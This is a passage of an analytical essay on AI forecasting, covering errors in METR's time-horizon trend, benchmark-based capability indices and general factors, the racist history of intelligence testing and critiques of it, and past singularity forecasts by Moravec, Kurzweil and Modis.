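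The recent trend covers a much smaller range, with only six and a half doublings from the early GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The same threefold error would raise its doubling time from 131 days to about 173, and most of the apparent acceleration would disappear. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, raised this concern internally. Most of the long tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in estimating how long they take people could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025. In the January 2026 set, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had successful human timings.

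Errors in human task times may have doubled the apparent speed of progress in at least one case. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs whose lengths engineers had estimated rather than measured. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the engineers may have underestimated the easier repairs. If a 30-minute repair is recorded as taking 10 minutes, the range of task lengths looks wider than it is, so the same improvement in models appears as faster growth in the horizon.

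The errors could also make the trend look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they would for a typical tester, and correcting for this would make the trend steeper. Witkin's suspicion about specialists, if correct, would make it flatter. METR could settle much of this by releasing more detail about who attempted which tasks.

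The choice of tasks has already changed the measured rate of progress. METR's January revision cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, with mostly the same models. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The revision dropped faulty tasks and doubled the number of long ones, so METR's view that the new set is better seems fair, but the 131-day doubling time still describes progress on that particular set.

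A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, makes the same point about tasks of two to four hours. It counts only six in the original set, most of them cybersecurity contests, and suggests that a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests. For a single model, the error would be in the level of its horizon. If the whole industry began doing this in 2025, newer models would gain and older ones would not, so the trend line would steepen. The January note concedes that METR did "the least work we could to establish a sufficiently robust result". It describes the small set as adequate for the original trend but a problem since.

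Most of the modelling choices matter less than the choice of tasks. Correcting the human times for random error lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes and barely changes the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. This would lengthen the doubling time from the early GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 by about 9 percent, a much smaller change than swapping the tasks makes.

The most consequential objection is that progress may be slower on real work than on tests. Naam compares OpenAI's internal records for June and October 2026 and finds that the company's 80% horizon on its own research tasks grew far more slowly than projected from METR's chart. If real work were harder by a constant margin, the trend would only be delayed, but a widening gap means that test results overstate the pace of progress.

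METR's evidence against this, the 2025 comparison of messier and tidier tasks, is rather thin. Kwa and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work needed to automate software engineers' jobs. Naam's evidence is thin too, since it covers four months at one company and relies on a conversion from another index. We would learn much more from another year of internal records from several companies than from another reanalysis of METR's 228 tasks.

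Even a perfectly measured slope would not show how the slope will change. METR declines to fit an S-curve, because it has seen no slowdown and the early part of such a curve gives almost no information about its ceiling. Growth could also keep accelerating. According to the January note, there is some merit in the argument that an AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. The AI Futures Project builds this into its forecasting model with a parameter for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. According to the note, changing that parameter alone moves the forecast for the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating it.

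## Intelligence testing, capability scores and the charge of racism

METR's time horizon mostly covers programming. To compare models across many subjects, forecasters use a capability index, a single score estimated from a model's results on many benchmarks. Naam used one to convert recent models' abilities into hours on METR's scale. The statistics behind these indices come largely from intelligence testing, several of whose pioneers believed it would show that some races and classes were superior to others. Some critics argue that AI researchers have inherited these prejudices as well as the methods.

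### From Galton to AI benchmarks

Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, credits the English scientist Francis Galton with the first systematic attempt to measure intellectual ability directly. Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that people inherit mental ability and that this ability determines their success in life. He coined the word "eugenics" and wanted to discourage the poor from having children. He also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which AI researchers now use every day.

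In 1905, the French psychologist Alfred Binet assembled a set of short, varied tasks to find children who needed special teaching. He did not design it to rank everyone else. A year earlier, the English psychologist Charles Spearman had noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single hidden quantity, g, explained this.

American psychologists turned Binet's test into a way of ranking whole populations. Lewis Terman of Stanford published an expanded version in 1916, helped establish the IQ score, and predicted that testing would reveal "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence". During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results in a 1923 book that placed "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. According to Cave, the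 book contributed to racial segregation and stricter immigration laws. Brigham, who also created the first SAT, later admitted that the analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

AI benchmarks also have origins outside intelligence testing. Raji and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers historically built them to show whether a method worked in a practical application, not to measure general mental ability. Psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, became more important when researchers wanted to combine benchmark scores.

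### Extracting a general factor

Suppose researchers give five tests to a large group of models, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.82. (A correlation of 1 means two scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.) Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of the five scores that captures the most variation between models.

The researchers first rescale each test so that its scores have a variance, or spread, of 1. The total variance is then 5. Because all the correlations are equal, the best combination gives every test the same weight, and its variance is

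1 + 4 × 0.82 = 4.28

When k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of their variation. For five tests correlated at 0.82, that share is 4.28/5, so one number accounts for 86 percent of the variation. The other four components account for 3.6 percent each.

This calculation uses only the correlations, so the answer is 86 percent whatever caused them. Spearman explained the correlations by proposing that every test draws on g. If each score is 0.906 times g plus something specific to the test, any two tests will correlate at 0.906 × 0.906, or 0.82.

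The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern can arise without any g. If a mind has 100 small, unrelated skills and each test draws on a random 82 of them, any two tests will share about 67 skills. That is 82 percent of the skills each test uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.82. The first component again accounts for 86 percent of the variance, although this mind has no general ability.

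Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates "psychometric g", a statistical summary of test scores, from "psychological g", a real capacity that causes them. A forecaster can ignore the difference when summarising existing tests, but not when predicting abilities that nobody has tested. If Spearman's theory holds for AI models, a gain in psychological g should improve their performance on nearly everything. If Thomson's theory holds instead, a gain will spread only to tasks that use the skills that improved.

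The percentages also depend on the number of tests. Even if five tests were unrelated, the first component would account for at least 20 percent of the variance, and with two unrelated tests it would account for at least 50 percent.

### General factors among AI models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, treated AI models like people taking a set of mental tests. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the models were slight variations on others, so Ilić and Gignac used a clustering program and the similarity of the models' names to cut the list to 591.

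Ilić and Gignac found that all 66 correlations between their 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. In people, the average is usually 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. Their method was stricter than principal components analysis, which would have given at least 75 percent.

The correlations are strong partly because of the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 consisted of questions from a single benchmark, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. The tests were also unusually reliable, partly because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

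Model size is one likely common cause. Models with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, tended to score higher on the general factor (a correlation of 0.54), though the gains flattened as models grew. Half of the models had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not hold among the largest models.

Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. A model that has read enormous amounts of text may know a great deal without being good at solving unfamiliar problems, and their tests could not separate knowledge from problem-solving ability well.

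To find out whether the factor was changing, Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but 58 percent of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks. Among those 19, the first component explained 90 percent of the variance.

Part of that 90 percent reflects progress, since the later models beat the earlier ones at almost everything. After Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's average rise over time, the correlations fell to an average of 0.71 and the first component's share fell to 77 percent. Models that were unusually good for their date on one benchmark still tended to be so on the others.

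Krakauer then compared models released around the same time.

| Release period | Models | Benchmarks | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer takes the decline as a sign that companies' models were specialising, as developers turned to reasoning models, tools and extra training on code. That is plausible, but the last row provides almost no evidence, because if four models had random scores on four unrelated tests, the first component would still explain about 60 percent of the variance on average. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

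The fall from 92 to 77 percent is better evidence, though seven models are still very few. Krakauer's tests show that each of the two periods had a general factor, but not that its strength differed between them. A separate test found a significant change in early 2024, but Krakauer warns that the test can't separate a change in structure from the passing of time.

The benchmarks may also have become too easy. Average scores rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods. When most models get nearly everything right on a test, more of the remaining difference between them is noise, and correlations fall even if no model has specialised.

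Krakauer's claim that abilities trade off against each other is weaker. After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But removing the first component from five equally correlated tests leaves an average of −0.25, whatever the tests measure. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and short programming problems at 0.53, which suggests that each pair shares something besides the general factor.

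A general factor describes differences within a group of models, so a strong one doesn't mean that the models are very capable. Krakauer found the strongest factor among the weaker models of 2023 and early 2024. A general factor is also different from "general intelligence" in the sense of human-level ability.

### Epoch AI's capability index

Researchers have trouble drawing a long trend line because few old and new models have scores on the same benchmarks. A test that GPT-2 could attempt is far too easy for a recent model. Schools have a similar problem comparing pupils who sit different exams, and educational testers developed item response theory to solve it. They estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils together, so a pupil gets more credit for the same mark on a harder exam.

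Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted this idea for the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that controls how sharply the benchmark separates models with capability near D. When C equals D, the formula gives 50 percent. It has the same S-shape as METR's curve, but Ho and colleagues estimate difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases it on how long humans take to do the tasks.

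Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks, both of difficulty 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The last row of the table below extends Epoch's example with the same formula.

| Model's index score | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
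| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |

ARC-AGI is better for distinguishing a model with a capability score of 140 from one with a score of 150, but it is nearly useless above 160, where every model gets almost full marks. WeirdML separates neighbouring models less clearly but works over a wider range.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores at once. This method can compare two models with no benchmark in common if enough other models have scores on both models' benchmarks.

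The zero and unit size of this scale are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius scale. Epoch fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. If the formula is right, a difference of ten points means the same thing anywhere on the scale, but it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Ho and colleagues did not give the program the models' release dates or the amount of computation companies had used. Even so, the leading models' scores rose roughly in a straight line over time. The index also accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. That is encouraging, though any two measures that rise steadily over the years will correlate fairly well.

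They also found that the pace of progress had nearly doubled from about April 2024. But when they applied the same method to invented data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one in 38 percent of cases on average. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

In true item response theory, educational testers use the answer to each question. Ho and colleagues base their index on each benchmark's average score instead, because the individual answers are often unavailable. If someone split a benchmark into two halves and entered them separately, it would count roughly twice, even though the questions and answers were the same.

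Ho and colleagues say that one number cannot capture everything a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single number explained 81 percent of the variation on average.

A single number works much less well when people join the comparison. Most people find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and do little better than guessing on graduate science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, therefore estimated four abilities instead of one in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). In late August 2026 it placed the best models above every group of human experts on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but below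 the experts on what it called "fluid intelligence", which it defined mainly by abstract puzzles. (By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, one of those puzzle tests, according to ARC Prize, which runs it.)

The four abilities came partly from the researchers' choices. Only 6 percent of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the program produced different sets of abilities. The runs produced the same abilities only after the researchers added two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The researchers also chose the names. They called the part of the scores that ARC-AGI and similar puzzles share "fluid intelligence", which makes it sound more like a discovery about minds.

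### A definition of AGI based on human abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, borrow from psychometrics in a different way. They define AGI as an AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. To decide which skills to include, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from about a century of studies of how people's scores on different tests correlate. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and narrow skills at the bottom.

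Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10 points. The co-authors include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, who disagree about much else in AI, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
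| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The definition gives a vague word a meaning that people can check. Anyone can dispute a particular score, and the zero for long-term memory storage is more informative than the total. Belsunces Gonçalves's complaint that promoters can keep changing what AGI means has less force against a published list.

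One could object that a theory of human abilities may not suit AI models. Ilić and Gignac expected their models' scores to fall into four groups taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but found only the general factor and one smaller group that combined knowledge with reading. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they use the theory as a checklist of what people can do, and that the checklist works even if abilities are organised differently in a machine.

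Hendrycks and colleagues' total score is harder to defend. They compare a mind to an engine whose overall "horsepower" depends on its weakest part, but adding up the ten scores lets strong parts make up for weak ones. An AI could score 90 percent and still remember nothing from one day to the next. They acknowledge this and recommend reporting all ten scores.

### The charge of racism

Cave argues that people have used the idea of intelligence to justify hierarchies since Aristotle, who held that those without reason were slaves by nature. European colonisers later claimed that superior intellect gave them the right to rule. Cave considers intelligence a value-laden term because calling people intelligent praises them as well as describing them, and he suggests that the term's history may still influence hopes and fears about AI. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further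 in 2024, arguing that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics through a group of futurist ideologies.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) compare IQ tests with AI benchmarks in *Making Intelligence*. In both cases, someone chooses the tasks, decides what counts as success and often weights the results to produce a ranking. They argue that each step involves ethical choices. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, including the assumption that AI research goals are free of values.

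These arguments contain at least four claims that someone could accept or reject separately: that the methods have a tainted origin, that researchers mistake a statistic for a real thing, that the choice of tasks hides value judgments, and that ranking by intelligence is a political act.

### Tainted origins and the Gottfredson citation

A citation in a Microsoft paper gave critics a recent example of the link. In March 2023, Microsoft researchers published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which argued that GPT-4 showed early signs of general intelligence because it could solve new problems in fields such as mathematics, medicine and law. The following month Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland, pointed out in a short note titled *Linda Gottfredson* that the paper's definition of intelligence came from Gottfredson, an American psychologist. The note linked to a page about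 her by the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks hate groups.

Gottfredson had drafted "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement that the Wall Street Journal published in December 1994. It defended *The Bell Curve*, whose claims about race and intelligence had caused an uproar earlier that year. Gottfredson sent the statement to 131 experts, and 52 signed it. That is fewer than half, which matters when people cite the statement as the consensus of the field.

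The definition lists abilities such as reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning from experience. It doesn't mention race, and the Microsoft researchers could have written much the same list without Gottfredson. Removing the citation would not change which problems GPT-4 solved. Critics can fairly fault the researchers as scholars for not knowing, or not caring enough, where their definition came from.

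Judging work by its citations would also condemn researchers who are unlikely targets for a charge of racism. Krakauer cites Gottfredson on how well g predicts job performance, and then argues that AI researchers should pay less attention to general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues took their "horsepower" comparison from Arthur Jensen, a psychologist notorious for arguing that genes partly explain racial gaps in IQ. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also quote Jensen on what makes a test valid. None of these researchers endorses Jensen's or Gottfredson's views on race by citing their work.

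The broader argument from origins has the same weakness. The accuracy of IQ tests does not depend on the motives of the people who developed them, whether Binet's wish to help struggling children or Terman's racism. Cave tells the history to criticise the concept, but says that it "does not impugn the entire psychometric enterprise" and takes no position on the science of general intelligence.

The critics also depend on psychometrics. When they ask whether a benchmark has construct validity, they use an idea that the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out for psychological tests in 1955. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li list several kinds of validity that researchers have applied to intelligence tests, including ecological validity, which means that performance carries over from the laboratory to real life. Witkin's complaint about METR's tidy tasks is about ecological validity.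 Rejecting psychometrics because of its founders would mean rejecting this criticism too.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li want benchmark designers to learn from intelligence research and from its feminist and antiracist critics. Knowing the history of intelligence testing can also help researchers decide where to look for surviving bias. For example, somebody who knows how testers once judged immigrants might ask how much an AI test depends on language and culture. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. A researcher can check how much that matters by translating or replacing the questions.

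The racial conclusions have no counterpart in Epoch's index. It scores AI models, and its formula contains nothing about heredity or human groups. A critic who thinks prejudice has survived in the index needs to say which benchmark or calculation contains it.

### Treating a statistic as a thing

Cave quotes the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wrote that the history of intelligence science began with "the abstraction of intelligence as a single entity". Testers found that scores correlated, summarised the correlations in one number, then treated that number as a substance people had more or less of.

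This criticism is much stronger than the argument from origins. Thomson's example shows that the first component can account for 86 percent of the variance even when no general ability exists. The criticism does not depend on the founders' politics, and psychometricians have argued about it among themselves for over a century.

Ho and colleagues mostly avoid the error. They treat the index as a summary, test how well it predicts scores, and report where it fails. Forecasters may be right that models are getting better at things nobody has tested, such as running a company or judging character, but they make the error when they conclude this from a rising index alone.

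The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and argues that no single linear scale can capture this without arbitrary choices. On this view, neither a high IQ test score nor an absurd mistake on an easy question is enough to judge an AI's general intelligence. This weakens the case of people who cite chatbots' mistakes as proof that AI progress is an illusion.

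The four-ability index gives practical support to this view, because a single scale could not rank people and models correctly on both puzzles and science questions. Any horizontal line marked "human level" on a chart of capability scores has the same problem, since a model may be far above human level in chemistry and below it in remembering yesterday's conversation.

### Values in the choice of tasks

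Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li call intelligence a "thick concept", one that both describes and evaluates, like "health" or "open-minded". Researchers cannot decide which abilities belong to intelligence without deciding which ones matter. Some psychologists try to avoid the problem by defining their subject as g, which they can calculate. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li answer that g covers only the most general level of ability, and that researchers still have to decide whether g is important and what a good test should predict.

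The AGI score depends heavily on which abilities are counted and how they are weighted. GPT-5 scored 57 percent with equal weights. With the same test results, it would have scored 90 percent if Hendrycks and colleagues had counted only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, or 32 percent if they had given long-term memory storage half of the total weight. They say that they chose equal weights to reward breadth and that other weights could be reasonable.

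The choice of tests matters much less when an index is built from closely related ones. Suppose two groups of researchers have different values, and each picks five tests that the other did not use. If all ten tests correlate with each other at 0.82, the two groups' average scores will correlate at 0.96, and they will rank the models almost identically. If the tests correlate at only 0.3, the averages will correlate at 0.68, and the groups will often disagree about which model is better. So the strength of this objection depends partly on how closely the tests correlate, which researchers can measure. If Krakauer is right that the general factor is weakening, the choice of tests is becoming more important.

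This reassurance applies only to tests that someone has run. Ho and colleagues think their 38 benchmarks probably lean towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. An ability that no benchmark covers, such as comforting a frightened patient, has no effect on the index, and no statistical method can show how strongly it would have correlated with the rest. The critics are right that someone had to decide what was worth testing.

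Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a plan to let users who disagree with Epoch's selection of benchmarks build an index from their own subset. This would help someone who cares more about biology than programming, but not someone whose concerns have no benchmark, and critics often lack the money to create one.

### Ranking as a political act

Intelligence rankings have done great harm to people, including by sending them to worse schools and keeping their relatives out of the country, so critics are understandably wary of new ones. A low rank does not harm an AI model in these ways. The political question is therefore whether ranking machines by intelligence changes how people treat one another.

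Cave suggests that constant talk about the supreme importance of intelligence could make the technology industry less welcoming to people whom others already assume to be less brilliant. A 2015 American study found fewer women and fewer African Americans in academic fields whose members believed that success required innate brilliance. A 2010 study found that managers in organisations that emphasised merit favoured men over women who performed equally well.

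Cave offers this as a hypothesis, and neither study examined AI scores or how people talk about AI. Researchers could test it, for example by showing employers different descriptions of AI progress before they assess job applicants. If the effect were real, it would be a reason to talk about AI differently, but it would not make any capability score less accurate.

Cave similarly suggests that affluent white men may be especially quick to imagine a superintelligent machine dominating them, because they have long justified their own position by their supposed intellect. This could explain why some people find the danger easy to believe in, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

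Measuring machines against a standard person raises the most serious political problem. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, a brilliant mathematician blind from birth would lose most of the 10 points for vision, and a deaf one most of the points for hearing and speech. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the scale for machines and don't propose to score people with it. But they call a score of 100 percent "general intelligence", and disability advocates have objected for decades to standardised tests that treat one kind of mind as the norm. Calling the total "coverage of ten human abilities" would avoid implying that blind or deaf people are less intelligent, without changing any of the measurements.

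## From singularity forecasts to AI trend lines

Like intelligence testing, singularity forecasting is a contested predecessor of AI forecasting. Since the 1970s, a few roboticists and inventors have charted the growth of computer power to predict when machines would match the human brain. Some also expected a "singularity", a point when technology would change so fast that it would cause a break in human history. Singularitarians, who expect this soon, overlapped with the early AI safety community, and some critics treat that overlap as a reason to distrust the community's forecasts today.

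### From the retina to the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to know how much computer power a robot would need to think like a person. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started with the retina, because researchers understood it fairly well and had written vision programs that did a similar job.

A retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.

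Moravec then plotted how much computer power $1,000 could buy in each year since 1900, and the points curved upwards even on a logarithmic vertical axis. Computers had doubled in power every two years after the Second World War and were doubling about every year by the late 1990s. At that rate, a $1,000 machine would reach 100 trillion instructions a second in the 2020s.

Earlier forecasts had been too optimistic. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), Moravec recalls estimating in 1974 that a trillion operations a second would be enough, and that an Apollo-style effort could get there in ten years. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) suggested that machines might equal humans "perhaps by the next decade". In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec raised the requirement to 10 trillion operations a second and expected a $10,000 computer to meet it by about 2020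 or 2030.

The 1998 estimate was ten times higher again, but the date hardly moved because the price of computing was also falling faster. If computing power doubles every year, a tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by only 3.3 years. The method is attractive because even a crude guess gives a usable date, but it only works if hardware is the main thing missing.

Moravec knew that hardware needed software. He expected large computers "at the factory" to learn from huge training sets, after which manufacturers would copy the results into cheaper machines. This is quite close to how companies now train AI models.

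### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covered only the latest of the five technologies on the chart. He extended the trend back to mechanical calculators and forward to machines more powerful than all human brains combined.

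Kurzweil explained the trend by a feedback loop. Let V be the computer power a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because better computers help engineers design the next ones. Then dW/dt = cW, and both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, as e^(kt), the equation becomes dW/dt = c·e^(kt)·W, with the solution

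W = W₀ · exp[(c/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]

This is a "double exponential", in which the growth rate grows exponentially. (The formula Kurzweil printed simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly, but the equation does give a double exponential.) The price data fitted a curve of this kind, but they did not show that the feedback loop caused the curve, because nobody had measured W.

Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20,000 trillion calculations per second. He forecast that $1,000 would buy that much around 2023, and the computing power of the whole human race by about 2049.

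Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale for $1,600 in 2022, does about 80 trillion standard calculations a second. That is close to Moravec's figure for the brain but only about 1/240 of Kurzweil's, though the gap is smaller for the less precise calculations that AI models often use. Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly accurate, and Kurzweil's was too optimistic. But the card does not think like a person, and nobody could have predicted from either figure what it would be able to do.

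### The countdown that ends today

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted the singularity for 2045 and charted the history of life and technology. One chart, with logarithmic scales on both axes, plotted the time from each major event to the next against how long ago the event happened. The points formed a fairly straight line, with the gaps between events getting shorter towards the present.

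The blogger Kevin Drum agreed with most of the book but noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before publication. In *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly, he extended the line to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

The physicist Theodore Modis had collected the data for another central chart in the book, and his data show what went wrong. The table gives the last eight milestones in his list, which counts back from the year 2000.

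| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 |
| Greek democracy, the Buddha | 2,437 | 997 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 |
| Industrial revolution | 223 | 123 |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 100 | 50 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | – |

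Most of the gaps between milestones are about half the time that remained until 2000. If this pattern always held, infinitely many milestones would have to happen before 2000, which is also the year from which the author counts back. Someone who made such a list in 1900 would probably have found history converging on 1900, because people remember more of the recent past and think it more important.

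Kurzweil replied to Drum that nobody should extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that a logarithmic axis of years before the present cannot reach into the future. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had sped up in the past. Kurzweil is right about the mathematics, so the chart cannot support any date for the singularity. If people simply forget older events, it cannot show past acceleration either.

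Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, also raises the problem of memory, after somebody suggested adding Facebook to the list of milestones. Modis acknowledges adding dates to one timeline that had none, relying on personal guesses for another, and using a biology professor's homework assignment as a third. An exponential fitted to these milestones predicted the next one in 2009 and one every six days by 2022.

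### Ceilings and consequences

Modis's main objection is that exponential growth in nature is always the early part of an S-curve. The standard S-curve is

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Long before the midpoint this is almost identical to an exponential. The exponential runs 15 percent above it only when growth has reached 13 percent of the ceiling, and at that point about a sevenfold increase remains. Modis argued that the trends Kurzweil cited had got roughly that far, so they had at most a 14-fold increase left.

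Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve but expected a new technology to take over as the old one levelled off. Modis answered that a chain of small S-curves usually forms a larger one with its own ceiling. This may be true, but it doesn't help locate the ceiling. METR declines to fit an S-curve to its time horizons because it doesn't know where the ceiling would be.

Modis's own forecasts show how hard ceilings are to guess. Modis thought internet use had already reached its limit in the United States, at 72 percent of the population, and would level off at 33 percent outside the United States and the European Union, at least for a decade or so. About nine in ten Americans and two-thirds of people worldwide now use the internet.

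Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, doubted that technology was accelerating at all. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) compares his own life with that of a grandmother born in the 1880s, who saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen computers improve. Like Modis's milestones, the comparison depends on which inventions a person thinks important, but it is a useful reminder that faster chips do not automatically bring faster change elsewhere.

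Nordmann's better example is the brain-machine interface. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 this would be as fast as speech. Nordmann objected that sending each bit took tiring concentration, and that a higher bit rate would not change this. In 2023, researchers in California reported an implant that turned a paralysed woman's attempted speech into text at 78 words a minute, about half the usual speed of talking. The enthusiasts were right about the direction but too early, and the advance involved surgery and language models as well as a higher bit rate.

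Kurzweil's predictions for specific years offer a test of the same inference from computer power to daily life. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009, 2019 and later years. The table shows how several people scored these predictions. Kurzweil also has a $20,000 bet that a machine will pass for human by 2029.

| Year predicted | Who scored them | Statements | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
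|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | A second group of volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil's own score comes from IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), in which the science journalist John Rennie complains of loopholes in Kurzweil's predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that displays built into glasses would project images into people's eyes. When a blogger said this was wrong, Kurzweil answered that a few such displays existed and that the prediction "did not say that all displays would be this way".

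The two groups of volunteers took part in *Assessing Kurzweil*, a review by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. The later scores, which Slashdot reported, are even worse, with 52 percent of the judgments for 2019 plainly "false".

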